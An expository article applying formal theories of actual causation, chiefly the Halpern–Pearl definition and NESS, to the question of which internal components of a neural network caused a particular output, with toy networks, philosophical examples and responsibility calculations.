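# Which parts of a neural network caused its output: formal definitions

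## A neural network as a system of structural equations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of small calculations. Its components are the internal units that perform these calculations, whether single neurons, groups of neurons or whole layers. Actual causation is the branch of the theory of causality that deals with the causes of particular events, for example which of two approaching fires burned down a house. For a neural network, the question is which components caused its output on a particular input.

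Suppose a language model completes "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". Anyone who can run the model can inspect every component that was active, but it is not obvious which of them to call causes. Several components may contribute to the output together, and some may matter only because others stayed inactive.

### One output and the average over a task

Most researchers who study the inside of networks instead look for the components that matter on average. They collect hundreds of prompts of one kind and change a component's value on each, for instance by activation patching, which swaps in the component's value from a different prompt. They then average the effect on the output. The components with the largest average effects make up a circuit, the subset that supposedly carries out the task.

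Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) separates type causation ("drowsy driving causes crashes") from token or actual causation ("the drought caused the famine"). *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) distinguishes the prospective question of whether one variable could affect another from the retrospective question of whether a particular value of the first was the cause of a particular value of the second, given all the facts of one scenario.

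An average does not answer the retrospective question, because very different mechanisms can produce the same average. Mechanistic Validity's *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, a page from a project on testing claims about network internals, gives the example of a component with an average patching score of 0.5 over 100 inputs. The component may have contributed moderately on all of them, or it may have been decisive on 50 and irrelevant on the other 50.

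The components that matter for a task and those that matter on a single prompt seem to overlap more when the components are large. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top-scoring 10% of components. They then measured the share of a single prompt's circuit made up of components that recur on at least half of the prompts. The median share was 78% or 89% for large components, depending on the scoring method, but about 4% for individual neurons. A researcher who knows which neurons matter for a task can therefore infer very little about which ones mattered on one prompt. Some of this variation between prompts may be noise, because both scoring methods only approximate the effect of changing a component. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of large components shared only 23% of the components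 found in either circuit.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, explicitly allowed for noise and still found that one task can involve several mechanisms. They wrote variants of four standard tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the other variants of the same task. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first item listed in a prompt recovered 0.93 of the model's preference for the right answer on those prompts, but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item. These results compare groups of prompts, not individual runs, but they give reason to doubt that a task's circuit explains any given run.

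### The parts of a transformer

The simplest component is a neuron in a layered network. It multiplies each value from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU neuron can therefore output 0 over a range of inputs and become active once the sum rises above 0.

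Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have larger components as well. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, the residual stream, for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. For each layer,

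stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output.

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each token up to the current one, mixes their vectors according to those weights, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add together. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It passes the vector through a layer of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and adds the result back to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

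Since each component's output is added to a running sum, a component can influence any later component that takes its input from that sum, however many layers lie between them. A late head can also respond to the absence of something that an early head did not add. Li and Subramani studied models with two to four billion parameters, which have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks combined, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Each head, block and neuron takes a separate value at each token position.

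### Structural models, contexts and interventions

The theory of actual causation uses structural models, and Halpern and Pearl give the standard definition. A structural model has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each of which has one equation that computes its value from other variables. Each variable has a range of possible values. A context assigns a value to each exogenous variable.

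Their first example is a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could start. Let L = 1 if lightning strikes, M = 1 if the arsonist lights a match, and F = 1 if the forest burns. In a context where the wood is dry, the equation for the fire is F = 1 if L = 1 or M = 1, and F = 0 otherwise. The equal sign works like assignment in a programming language, in that the right-hand side determines the left and not the reverse.

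This asymmetry matters when someone intervenes. Setting L to 0 replaces the equation for L with the constant 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged, so the fire now depends only on the match. Setting F to 0 puts out the fire but has no effect on the lightning, L, or the match, M.

Halpern and Pearl restrict the main part of their account to acyclic models, in which the variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. Solving the equations in that order gives exactly one solution for each context, both before and after any intervention. A model with feedback may have several solutions or none.

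### One forward pass as a structural model

A feedforward network is a system of structural equations. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) contains an early, short proof. The neurons of each layer are functions of the layer before, and those functions are the structural equations. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) spells out the match for transformers. The prompt is the context, the activations and logits are the endogenous variables, and an intervention overwrites an activation and runs the rest of the network forward from there. Activation patching and setting a neuron to zero are both interventions of this kind.

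The model is acyclic because, within one forward pass, values flow only from earlier layers to later ones and never from a later token position back to an earlier one. Networks that loop, or that take their own output as the next input, need separate treatment. The model is also deterministic. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂) and notes that nothing is random once the input and the intervention are fixed.

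A chatbot can give two answers to one prompt partly because it usually draws its next word at random from the scores that the forward pass produced. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor with identical results, and describes all the routines in a language model's forward pass as deterministic. Even so, people who use a model through a shared server can still see its outputs vary. If a network does contain noise, the modeller can add the noise as further exogenous variables, as McGrath and colleagues point out.

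The equations of a neural network are known, unlike those of nearly every other subject of causal inference. An epidemiologist has to estimate the equations from data, and can never observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. A researcher with a network's weights can run the same input twice, once unchanged and once with a single activation changed, and read off every value in both runs. McGrath and colleagues write of "complete certainty" about the causal model, down to single parameters. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with weather, brains and economies, which nobody can measure or manipulate so precisely. However, a network has an enormous number of variables, and most have no obvious meaning.

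A network's equations determine what would happen under every possible intervention, but we need a further definition to say which of those facts make a component's value a cause. Geiger and colleagues grant that, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network are already known. Halpern and Pearl face a charge of circularity, because their models have causal relations built in from the start. They reply that the equations express general knowledge, such as that lightning can start fires, whereas the aim is to find the causes of one event in one fully specified scenario. I think this reply applies equally well to networks.

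Whether a component counts as a cause also depends on which variables the model contains. *Neural Network Attributions* shows that substituting each layer's functions into the next can eliminate the hidden layers, leaving a model with only inputs and outputs. This model computes the same function, but it has no variables for the internal components, so it cannot be used to ask whether they caused the output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) lists neurons, heads, whole layers and groups of these among the possible variables.

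### A primary component and its backup

A network with three components is enough to show why the definition is hard to get right. It has one input, x, and three equations:

- primary: P = x
- backup: B = ReLU(x − 1.5P)
- output: Y = P + B

The network's answer is "yes" when Y is at least 0.5 and "no" otherwise. A threshold like this is a common way to turn a continuous output into a binary outcome. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) uses the same threshold in a loan model, where a bank classifies an applicant as high risk if the score is 0.5 or more.

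In the context x = 1, P = 1. The backup computes ReLU(1 − 1.5) = ReLU(−0.5) = 0, so it stays inactive, and Y = 1 + 0 = 1. The answer is "yes", and all of Y's value comes from P.

Under the but-for test, the oldest test for a cause, something caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Hume stated the idea in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis gave it its modern form in 1973. A structural model makes the test exact. A component's value is a but-for cause of the outcome if setting the component to some other value and recomputing everything downstream changes the outcome. The test also applies to a set of components, if changing them together changes the outcome and changing only some of them would not.

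If we set P to 0, the backup computes ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, so Y = 0 + 1 = 1. The output is unchanged, and the answer is still "yes". No other value of P changes the answer either. With x = 1, the output is P + ReLU(1 − 1.5P), which has a minimum of 2/3 at P = 2/3, still above the threshold.

| Run with x = 1 | P | B | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| P set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
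| P set to 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | yes |
| B set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| P set to 0 and B set to 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | no |

So P alone is not a cause under the but-for test, even though it supplied the entire output. B alone is not a cause either, since a ReLU cannot go below 0 and raising B only raises Y. Changing both together does turn the answer to "no", so the pair P = 1 and B = 0 counts as a joint cause. The test thus gives B the same status as P, although B contributed nothing to the output.

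In this pattern, called preemption, one cause produces the outcome and also prevents a backup from producing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly everyone judges that the preempting event is a cause, though it names Beckers and Vennekens as dissenters. The pattern also occurs outside invented examples. When McGrath and colleagues disabled attention layers in a language model with seven billion parameters, a later attention layer increased its contribution. Their toy model of this effect is close to the network above, but has a sudden jump in place of the ReLU. They were unsure whether the original layer or the parts that compensate for its removal should be held responsible for the output, and suggested that the theory of actual causation might help.

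A useful definition here must determine whether each component was a cause of the output in one particular run, including components whose removal would have changed nothing. If it names several components together as a cause, it must also specify what it means to be part of that cause, so that P and B don't count equally merely because the answer changes only when both of them change.

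## The Halpern–Pearl definition of a cause and of its parts

The but-for test fails on P = 1 because the backup, B, starts up as soon as P drops. But in the actual run, B stayed at 0. If we hold B at 0 and then set P to 0, the output falls to 0 and the answer changes to "no". The Halpern–Pearl definition, the most influential definition of actual causation, lets us hold other variables at their actual values in this way and then check whether changing the candidate cause changes the outcome.

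Halpern and Pearl published the first version of the definition in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) simplified it by restricting what the tester may do to the other variables. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses this modified version because it is clearer and takes less computation to check.

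### The three conditions

Call the candidate cause C = c, where C is a set of variables and c lists their actual values. Call the outcome φ and its negation ¬φ. The notation [C ← c′] φ means that φ holds once someone has set the variables in C to the values c′ and recomputed everything downstream. The model and the context stay the same throughout. In the form that Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, give, C = c is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

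- AC1: C = c and φ are both true in the actual run.
- AC2: There is a set W of variables outside C, with actual values w, and a choice of alternative values c′ for C, such that [C ← c′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- AC3: No smaller set made up of only some of the variables in C satisfies AC2.

AC1 requires that the proposed cause and the effect both happened. A neuron that output 0 cannot have caused anything by outputting 1, and nothing can have caused an answer that the network did not give.

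AC2 requires that setting C to some alternative values c′ changes the outcome while the variables in W keep their actual values. W is the witness set, and W together with c′ is the witness. The tester may choose any witness set, including the empty one. If it is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so any single value that passes the but-for test is an actual cause.

AC3 requires a cause to be minimal, which excludes unnecessary parts. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also satisfy AC2, but AC3 excludes the sneeze. The smaller set does not have to use the same witness as the larger one. The tester can remove a variable from the candidate cause and hold it at its actual value instead. If changing the remaining variables still changes the outcome, the larger set was not minimal.

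A value is part of a cause if it belongs to some C = c that satisfies all three conditions. Belonging to a set that changes the outcome is not enough, because the set may include values that aren't needed to change it. A value that satisfies the conditions alone is a cause by itself, while each value in a larger cause is only a part of it. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often a part of a cause in this sense.

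### The primary component and its backup again

In the three-component network with x = 1, the actual values are P = 1, B = 0 and Y = 1, and the outcome is "Y is at least 0.5".

P = 1 satisfies AC2 with the witness set {B}. Setting P to 0 and holding B at 0 gives Y = 0 + 0 = 0, so the answer is "no". Any value of P below 0.5 would also work. AC3 holds because no set smaller than a single variable could change the outcome, so P = 1 is a cause.

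B = 0 does not satisfy AC2. It failed the but-for test, and holding P at its actual value makes no difference because P does not depend on B.

B = 0 is not part of a larger cause either. The pair P = 1 and B = 0 passed the but-for test in the previous section, but it fails AC3 because P = 1 satisfies AC2 alone. Every other set containing both fails for the same reason. The output value Y = 1 is trivially a cause of Y being at least 0.5, so any set containing both Y = 1 and B = 0 also fails AC3. The definition therefore counts P = 1, which produced the output, as a cause and excludes B = 0.

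This result depends on which variables the model includes and which values they can take. If B could take the value −1, setting it to −1 would give Y = 0, and B = 0 would be a but-for cause. If a researcher removed the backup from the model by substituting its equation into the one for Y, there would be no variable to hold at 0, and P = 1 would no longer be a cause.

### Preemption: two rocks and one bottle

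In the standard example of preemption, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not. Suzy's throw is the preempting cause and Billy's is the backup, so a good definition should count only hers as a cause.

The usual model has five variables, each 0 or 1: Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT), Suzy's rock hits (SH), Billy's rock hits (BH) and the bottle shatters (BS). The equations are:

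- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise 0
- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1, and otherwise 0

When both children throw, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. Suzy's throw is a cause with the witness set {BH}, because the bottle stays whole if she does not throw and BH is held at its actual value of 0. The same argument does not work for Billy's throw. If he does not throw, Suzy's rock still hits, and holding SH at its actual value of 1 also shatters the bottle.

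The but-for test gives a much less useful answer. Woydt and colleagues show that no single value in this model passes it, but four pairs do, each combining one of Suzy's variables (ST or SH) with one of Billy's (BT or BH). The modified definition replaces these four pairs with two causes, ST = 1 and SH = 1, neither of which includes Billy's variables.

The variables for the two hits are essential. A simpler model with only ST, BT and BS would have the equation BS = 1 if ST = 1 or BT = 1. This model treats the children identically, so no definition could count only one child's throw as a cause. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the model as an advantage, because they think the argument should be about which model better represents the things we care about.

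### Overdetermination: two fires or one

In overdetermination, unlike preemption, both processes run to completion, and either alone would have been enough to produce the effect. The forest fire from the previous section is overdetermined if lightning strikes (L = 1) and the arsonist lights a match (M = 1). Halpern compares this with a wetter forest, which burns only if both occur.

| Form | Equation | F if only L changes to 0 | F if both change to 0 | Causes of F = 1 |
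|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | F = max(L, M) | 1 | 0 | one joint cause: L = 1 and M = 1 |
| Both are needed | F = min(L, M) | 0 | 0 | two causes: L = 1; M = 1 |

In the "either" form, the match still starts the fire if the lightning is removed. A witness set can only hold the match at its actual value, 1, so the lightning is not a cause by itself. Both values have to change to prevent the fire, so the lightning and the match are each part of one joint cause. In the "both" form, removing either one prevents the fire, so each is a cause by itself, and AC3 excludes the pair.

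The labels can sound backwards because a sufficient cause is called only "part" of a cause, while one that could have done nothing without the other is called a cause. They follow from AC2, which tests whether changing something changes the outcome. If a joint cause has two members, the outcome would still have occurred if either one alone had been absent. The older versions call the lightning and the match causes in both forms, which Halpern grants is arguably a strength, but they therefore cannot distinguish the two forms.

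Suppose two neurons each output 1, and the network answers "yes" if their sum reaches a threshold. The two activations form one joint cause of the "yes" if the threshold is 1, and two separate causes if it is 2.

Modeling how the fire started in more detail can turn a part of a cause into a cause by itself. Halpern adds three variables to the "either" form, for a fire from lightning alone, from the match alone, and from both together, and the forest burns if any of them is 1. In the actual run only the third is 1. If we hold the first two at 0 and remove the lightning, the third drops to 0 and the "match alone" variable cannot switch on, so there is no fire. The lightning is therefore a cause by itself, and so is the match. A network with separate neurons for "only the first feature", "only the second" and "both" would give the same result. Halpern defends this result by arguing that anyone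 who includes such variables presumably cares which mechanism produced the fire.

### Three versions of the witness set

Halpern and Pearl's original idea was to test a candidate cause under hypothetical conditions, called contingencies, that do not interfere with the processes actually at work. It was hard to specify which contingencies meet this requirement. The 2001 and 2005 versions let the tester set the variables in W to values they did not actually have, such as "Billy does not throw". This is so permissive that both versions need a further condition to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause.

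| Version | Values allowed for W | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | any values w′ | With C at its actual values and W at w′, φ still holds, even if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values |
| Updated (2005) | any values w′ | The same, and φ must also hold if only some of the variables in W take their values from w′ |
| Modified (2015) | actual values only | none |

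The modified version needs no further condition, because that condition would hold automatically. If C and W both keep their actual values, nothing has changed, so the outcome stays the same.

The 2005 update was a response to an example by Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man loads and fires his own. The first man loads the gun, the second does not fire, and the third shoots the prisoner. Under the original version, loading the unused gun is a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on the loading if the second man had fired and the third had not. The updated version rules this out because it also requires the prisoner to die when only the third man's action changes, and in that case the prisoner would survive. The modified version also rules it out, because only actual facts can be held fixed and the second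 man did not fire.

The updated version still has questionable results. In Weslake's example, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and is on if at least two switches are in the same position. The first is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the lamp is on. Intuitively, the first switch contributed nothing. But if the second switch had been at 1, the first would have matched it, and moving the first to 0 would have turned the lamp off. The original and updated versions therefore count the first switch's position as a cause. The modified version counts only the positions of the two matching switches.

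A similar problem arises when an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee and a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway. Under the older versions of the definition, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, because the victim would have died without the antidote if the coffee had been poisoned. Under the modified version, the antidote is only part of a joint cause, together with the absence of poison.

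| Value | Original | Updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | cause | cause | cause |
| Billy's throw | no | no | no |
| Lightning, when either is enough | cause | cause | part |
| Loading the gun that nobody fires | cause | no | no |
| The lamp switch that matches no other | cause | cause | no |
| Antidote to absent poison | cause | cause | part |

An election with a third candidate gives another reason to prefer the modified version. If A beats B by 17 votes to 2, none of the versions counts the votes for B as causes of A's victory. But if a third candidate, C, stands and receives no votes, the older versions do count them as causes. They allow a contingency in which eight of A's supporters switch to C, making the score 9–2–8, and one B voter switching to C would then produce a tie. The modified version does not count B's votes as causes. A language model chooses among thousands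 of possible next tokens, so contingencies like this would be available everywhere.

Halpern and Pass argue that holding variables at their actual values has a natural use beyond getting the rock-throwing example right, because it isolates one route of influence. Suppose an applicant's gender affects a bank's loan decision partly through salary and partly through how reliable the bank thinks men and women are. To study the influence through salary alone, we hold perceived reliability at its actual value and change gender. In 2001, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had already proposed a definition that always leaves exactly one route open and holds everything off that route fixed. Halpern points out that this definition misses some causes. If one component activates two others, and either of those is enough for the output, then holding one of them at its actual value keeps the output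 on even when the first component is switched off. The first component therefore never counts as a cause. The modified definition avoids this because the tester can leave both routes open.

*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) also gives the modified definition some support. It develops twelve definitions that start from sets of sufficient conditions, and one of them is equivalent to the modified definition.

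### From part of a cause to a cause

Halpern proved that if a value is part of a cause in the modified version, then it is a cause by itself in both the original and the updated versions.

Suppose C₁, …, Cₙ together form a cause in the modified version, so that setting them to alternative values c₁′, …, cₙ′ while holding a witness set W at its actual values changes the outcome. The proof that C₁ is a cause in the original version uses the contingency in which C₂, …, Cₙ take their alternative values and W keeps its actual values. Changing C₁ to c₁′ then changes the outcome, because it completes the joint change.

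It remains to show that the outcome still occurs as long as C₁ keeps its actual value. If it did not, changing C₂, …, Cₙ while holding C₁ fixed would change the outcome, so the smaller set C₂, …, Cₙ would satisfy AC2 and the original set would violate AC3. The same argument covers the further conditions in the older versions. If returning some other variable to its actual value changed the outcome, that variable could join the witness set, and if changing only some of C₂, …, Cₙ were enough, those few would form a smaller set that satisfies AC2. In the forest fire, the contingency is that the arsonist does not light the match, and the fire then depends on the lightning.

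The converse is false. The unused gun is a cause in the original version, and the unmatched lamp switch is a cause in both older versions, but neither is part of any cause in the modified version. A cause in the original version always has exactly one member. Halpern and Pearl believed the same of the updated version, but Halpern (2008) showed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that a cause in that version can have more than one.

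### Degrees of responsibility

Under all three versions, something either is a cause or is not. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern wanted to distinguish a voter for the winner in an 11–0 victory from one in a 6–5 victory. They built their measure of responsibility on the original version, under which both voters are causes of the victory, although only the second one's vote was decisive.

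They define the degree of responsibility of a value for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the value becomes decisive. If the value is not a cause, its responsibility is 0. Variables that the tester holds at their actual values do not count towards k. Suzy's throw therefore has responsibility 1 in the five-variable model, and so does P = 1 in the three-component network. In the simpler model without the two hits, Billy's throw has to change before Suzy's becomes decisive, so the responsibility of Suzy's throw is 1/2.

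The election works just like a threshold unit, a neuron that becomes active when the sum of its inputs reaches some threshold. Suppose a unit has eleven inputs, each equal to 1, and a threshold of six. The sum is 11. To make the unit inactive, we have to bring the sum down to 5 by setting six inputs to 0. Any six will do, so there are

11! / (6! × 5!) = 462

minimal causes in the modified version. Each input belongs to 252 of them. For any one input to become decisive, five others have to change first, so its responsibility is 1/6. With a threshold of one instead, all eleven inputs form a single joint cause, and each has responsibility 1/11. With a threshold of eleven, every input is a cause by itself and has responsibility 1.

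Each input is "part of a cause" whether the threshold is one or six, but its responsibility measures how redundant it is.

An input's degree of responsibility does not measure how much it contributed. For example, a unit might have inputs of 3, 2, 1 and 1 and be active when their sum is at least 4. Each input's only alternative value is zero, so removing an input means setting it to zero. The sum is 7, so the unit becomes inactive if we remove inputs worth at least 4. The minimal sets that do this are the 3 and the 2, the 3 and either 1, and the 2 and both 1s. No single input is decisive, since the sum is 4 even without the 3. But each becomes decisive after we remove one other input. Removing the 3 makes each remaining input decisive, and removing the 2 makes the 3 decisive. All four inputs therefore have responsibility 1/2, even though one is three times as large as another.

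The scores change with the threshold, while the inputs stay the same:

| Threshold | Minimal causes | Input 3 | Input 2 | Each input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four together | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3 and 2; 3 and both 1s | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 3 and 2; 3 and either 1; 2 and both 1s | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 3 alone; 2 and either 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 7 | each input alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

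At a threshold of 3 or 5, a larger input can have more responsibility than a smaller one, but the scores are never proportional to size. Counting the minimal causes that contain each input does not give proportional scores either. At a threshold of 4, the input of 3 belongs to three minimal causes and every other input belongs to two, so the input of 2 gets the same count as the inputs of 1.

A large input may not be part of any cause. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. If it takes 50 kilograms to kill them, the companies are a joint cause. If it takes 80, only the larger company is a cause, because its 100 kilograms are enough regardless of what the smaller one does. If it takes 120, each company is a cause on its own. Under the older versions of the definition, the answer for 80 kilograms depends on whether the larger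 company could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50.

The law typically holds the smaller company liable as a contributor, and Halpern suggests that a separate measure, the degree of blame, would capture this judgment better. Blame is the average degree of responsibility over the situations that an agent considers possible. A company that does not know how much the other has dumped can therefore bear some blame even if its pollutant was not a cause. The measure is sensible for companies but less useful for a network whose values are all known.

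Saying that something is "part of a cause" is therefore best understood as a claim about which changes would have altered the outcome. A researcher who wants to know how much each component added to a sum needs a different quantity.

### The henchman, the switch and the abnormal witness

Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, object that under the modified definition, the act of someone who is plainly guilty may not count as a cause. In their example, a gang leader and his henchman both shoot a victim, and either bullet would have been fatal. The henchman shoots if and only if the leader does. The leader's shot is a but-for cause, because without it neither man would have fired. But if only the henchman had held his fire, the leader's bullet would still have killed the victim. The two shots together fail AC3 because the leader's alone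 satisfies AC2, so the henchman's shot is not even part of a cause.

Rosenberg and Glymour call this result "morally intolerable". They calculate that even if the henchman obeys only with some probability, the probability that his action was a cause is still zero on Halpern's account of probabilistic cases. Halpern told them that he accepts the definition's result for cases with this structure. Rosenberg and Glymour agree that it is right for a machine, because if one stuck part forces a second part into the wrong state, an engineer should replace the first.

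The same structure is easy to build in a network. Suppose an early component has E = x, a later one has H = 9E, and the output is Y = E + H, with the answer "yes" if Y is at least 1. When x = 1, E = 1, H = 9 and Y = 10. Setting E to 0 also sets H to 0, which changes the answer to "no", so E = 1 is a cause. Setting H to 0 leaves Y = 1, so the answer is still "yes". H = 9 is therefore not part of any cause, although it supplied nine tenths of the output. This result is fine if the researcher wants to know where to intervene, but it seems wrong if she wants to know what produced the answer.

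The older versions do count H = 9 as a cause, because the tester can set E to 0 while leaving H at 9. So the restriction that removes the unused gun from the list of causes also removes the henchman.

The best reply is probably to describe the case in more detail. Rosenberg and Glymour's model uses one variable for both the leader's command and his shot. If we separate them, the command causes both shots, and the two shots form a joint cause of the death, because changing the outcome requires changing both. The henchman's shot is now part of a cause, as is the leader's. The equivalent step in the network is to treat E's direct contribution to the output as a separate component. This reply fits Halpern and Pearl's view that such disputes are about the choice of model, but it also means that a verdict of "no part" may only reflect a coarse choice of components.

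The definition can also count too many things as causes. Suppose an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, so the train arrives either way. With one variable for each track, the flip counts as a cause of the arrival, because if we hold "the train is on the left track" at its actual value of 0 and undo the flip, the train is on neither track and does not arrive. These equations are almost the same as those for the rocks if we take Billy's throw for granted, since the train takes the left track exactly when it does not take the right one, just as Billy's rock hits exactly when Suzy's does not. But most people would call Suzy's throw a cause and would not say the same of the flip.

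Halpern had already concluded in 2008 that causation must involve more than structural equations, and proposed adding information about what is normal. In a later version, which he developed with Hitchcock, a witness counts only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. It is abnormal for the train not to be on the left track when the switch points left, so the flip no longer counts as a cause.

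But Suzy's witness is abnormal in the same way. In it, Suzy does not throw and Billy, who never misses, throws and misses. Halpern acknowledges in his book that if we rank this situation as abnormal, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself, but he replies that it does not seem so abnormal after all. Rosenberg and Glymour find this unconvincing. They also examine his further proposals, which include picking the most normal witness among competing causes and counting the interventions needed to create a witness. Counting interventions penalises every variable that the tester holds at its actual value, even though the modified definition encourages holding variables this way. They conclude that every version with normality fails on the rock-throwing example, which the plain definition handles correctly.

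Their criticism is partly valid for networks too. The witness for P = 1 has P = 0 and B = 0 on an input of 1, a combination that the backup's equation rules out. If we excluded such witnesses as abnormal, P = 1 would no longer be a cause, and the problem that the definition was meant to solve would return.

If we allow them, we have to accept some odd causes. In another example from Hitchcock, the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote. All three versions count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, because the victim would die if the coffee contained the poison without the antidote. The same thing happens in a network with A = x, S = A and Y = 1 + A − S. S always cancels A, so Y is always 1. But with x = 1 and S held at 1, setting A to 0 gives Y = 0. A = 1 is therefore a cause of Y being at least 0.5, although A has no overall effect on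 the output for any input.

Halpern says that the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful, and he does not claim to have proved that his is the right one. Rosenberg and Glymour consider the plain modified definition clean and unambiguous but inadequate as a general tool, and they criticize its use in law and morality most harshly. When a researcher applies the definition to a network, it makes sense to report the witness along with the cause. Adding "with S held at 1" to "A = 1 is a cause" makes it clear that the effect appears only when S cannot respond. Without that addition, the statement sounds like a claim about what A does for the output.

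## Definitions that start from sufficient sets

Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, a value is a cause because changing it would have altered the outcome. Under an older family of definitions, a value is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual values that was enough to guarantee the outcome and would not have been enough without it. These definitions give a different result for the previous section's component H = 9, which supplied nine tenths of the output but was not part of any cause under Halpern–Pearl.

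### INUS and NESS

The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a well-known version in 1965, the INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the outcome. Suppose a short circuit burns down a house. The short circuit was insufficient, because the fire also required flammable material nearby. The two together were sufficient, and the material would not have caught fire without the short circuit. The combination was unnecessary, because houses can also burn down in other ways.

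The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a similar test for courts, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that all actually held and together sufficed for the outcome, and the set would not have sufficed without it. Halpern objected in 2008 that the test looks formal but does not define "sufficient". Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, supplies a definition using structural equations. C = c is a direct NESS cause of E = e if there is a set W of other components, with values w, such that:

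- C = c and W = w both hold in the actual run.
- C = c and W = w together guarantee E = e, whatever values all the other components take.
- W = w alone does not guarantee it.

C = c is a NESS cause of E = e if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from one to the other.

Suppose a unit fires if either of two inputs is on, and both are on. Each input guarantees that the unit fires, whatever the other does, and the empty set guarantees nothing, so each input is a NESS cause by itself. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, they are two parts of one joint cause. The definitions differ because a NESS cause only has to be necessary for one sufficient set, even if another is present. If the unit needs both inputs, each is again a NESS cause, so the NESS test does not distinguish the two kinds of unit.

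Mackie's wording doesn't quite fit the "either" unit, because each input is sufficient on its own rather than an insufficient part of a sufficient condition. He allowed for this with the phrase "at least an INUS condition". But he also required that no other sufficient condition be present, so on his account neither input caused the unit to fire.

### Which kind of sufficiency excludes the backup

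Beckers's later paper, *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, distinguishes three strengths of sufficiency. Suppose we set some components to given values.

- **Weak sufficiency:** the outcome follows if the rest of the network recomputes as usual.
- **Direct sufficiency:** the outcome follows whatever values the other components take.
- **Strong sufficiency:** the values guarantee some intermediate values, which guarantee further ones, and so on up to the outcome. Each step is directly sufficient for the next.

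We can require any of these kinds of sufficiency in the actual context only or in every context. We can test necessity by dropping the candidate from the set, as NESS does, or by giving it an alternative value. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition combines the alternative value with weak sufficiency in the actual context. Actual values are always weakly sufficient in that context, so the result depends on what happens when the candidate takes the alternative value.

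Requiring weak sufficiency in every context gives the wrong result when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and only Suzy's hits it. Billy's throw counts as a cause because the bottle shatters in every context where he throws, whether his rock or Suzy's hits it, but survives in contexts where neither throws.

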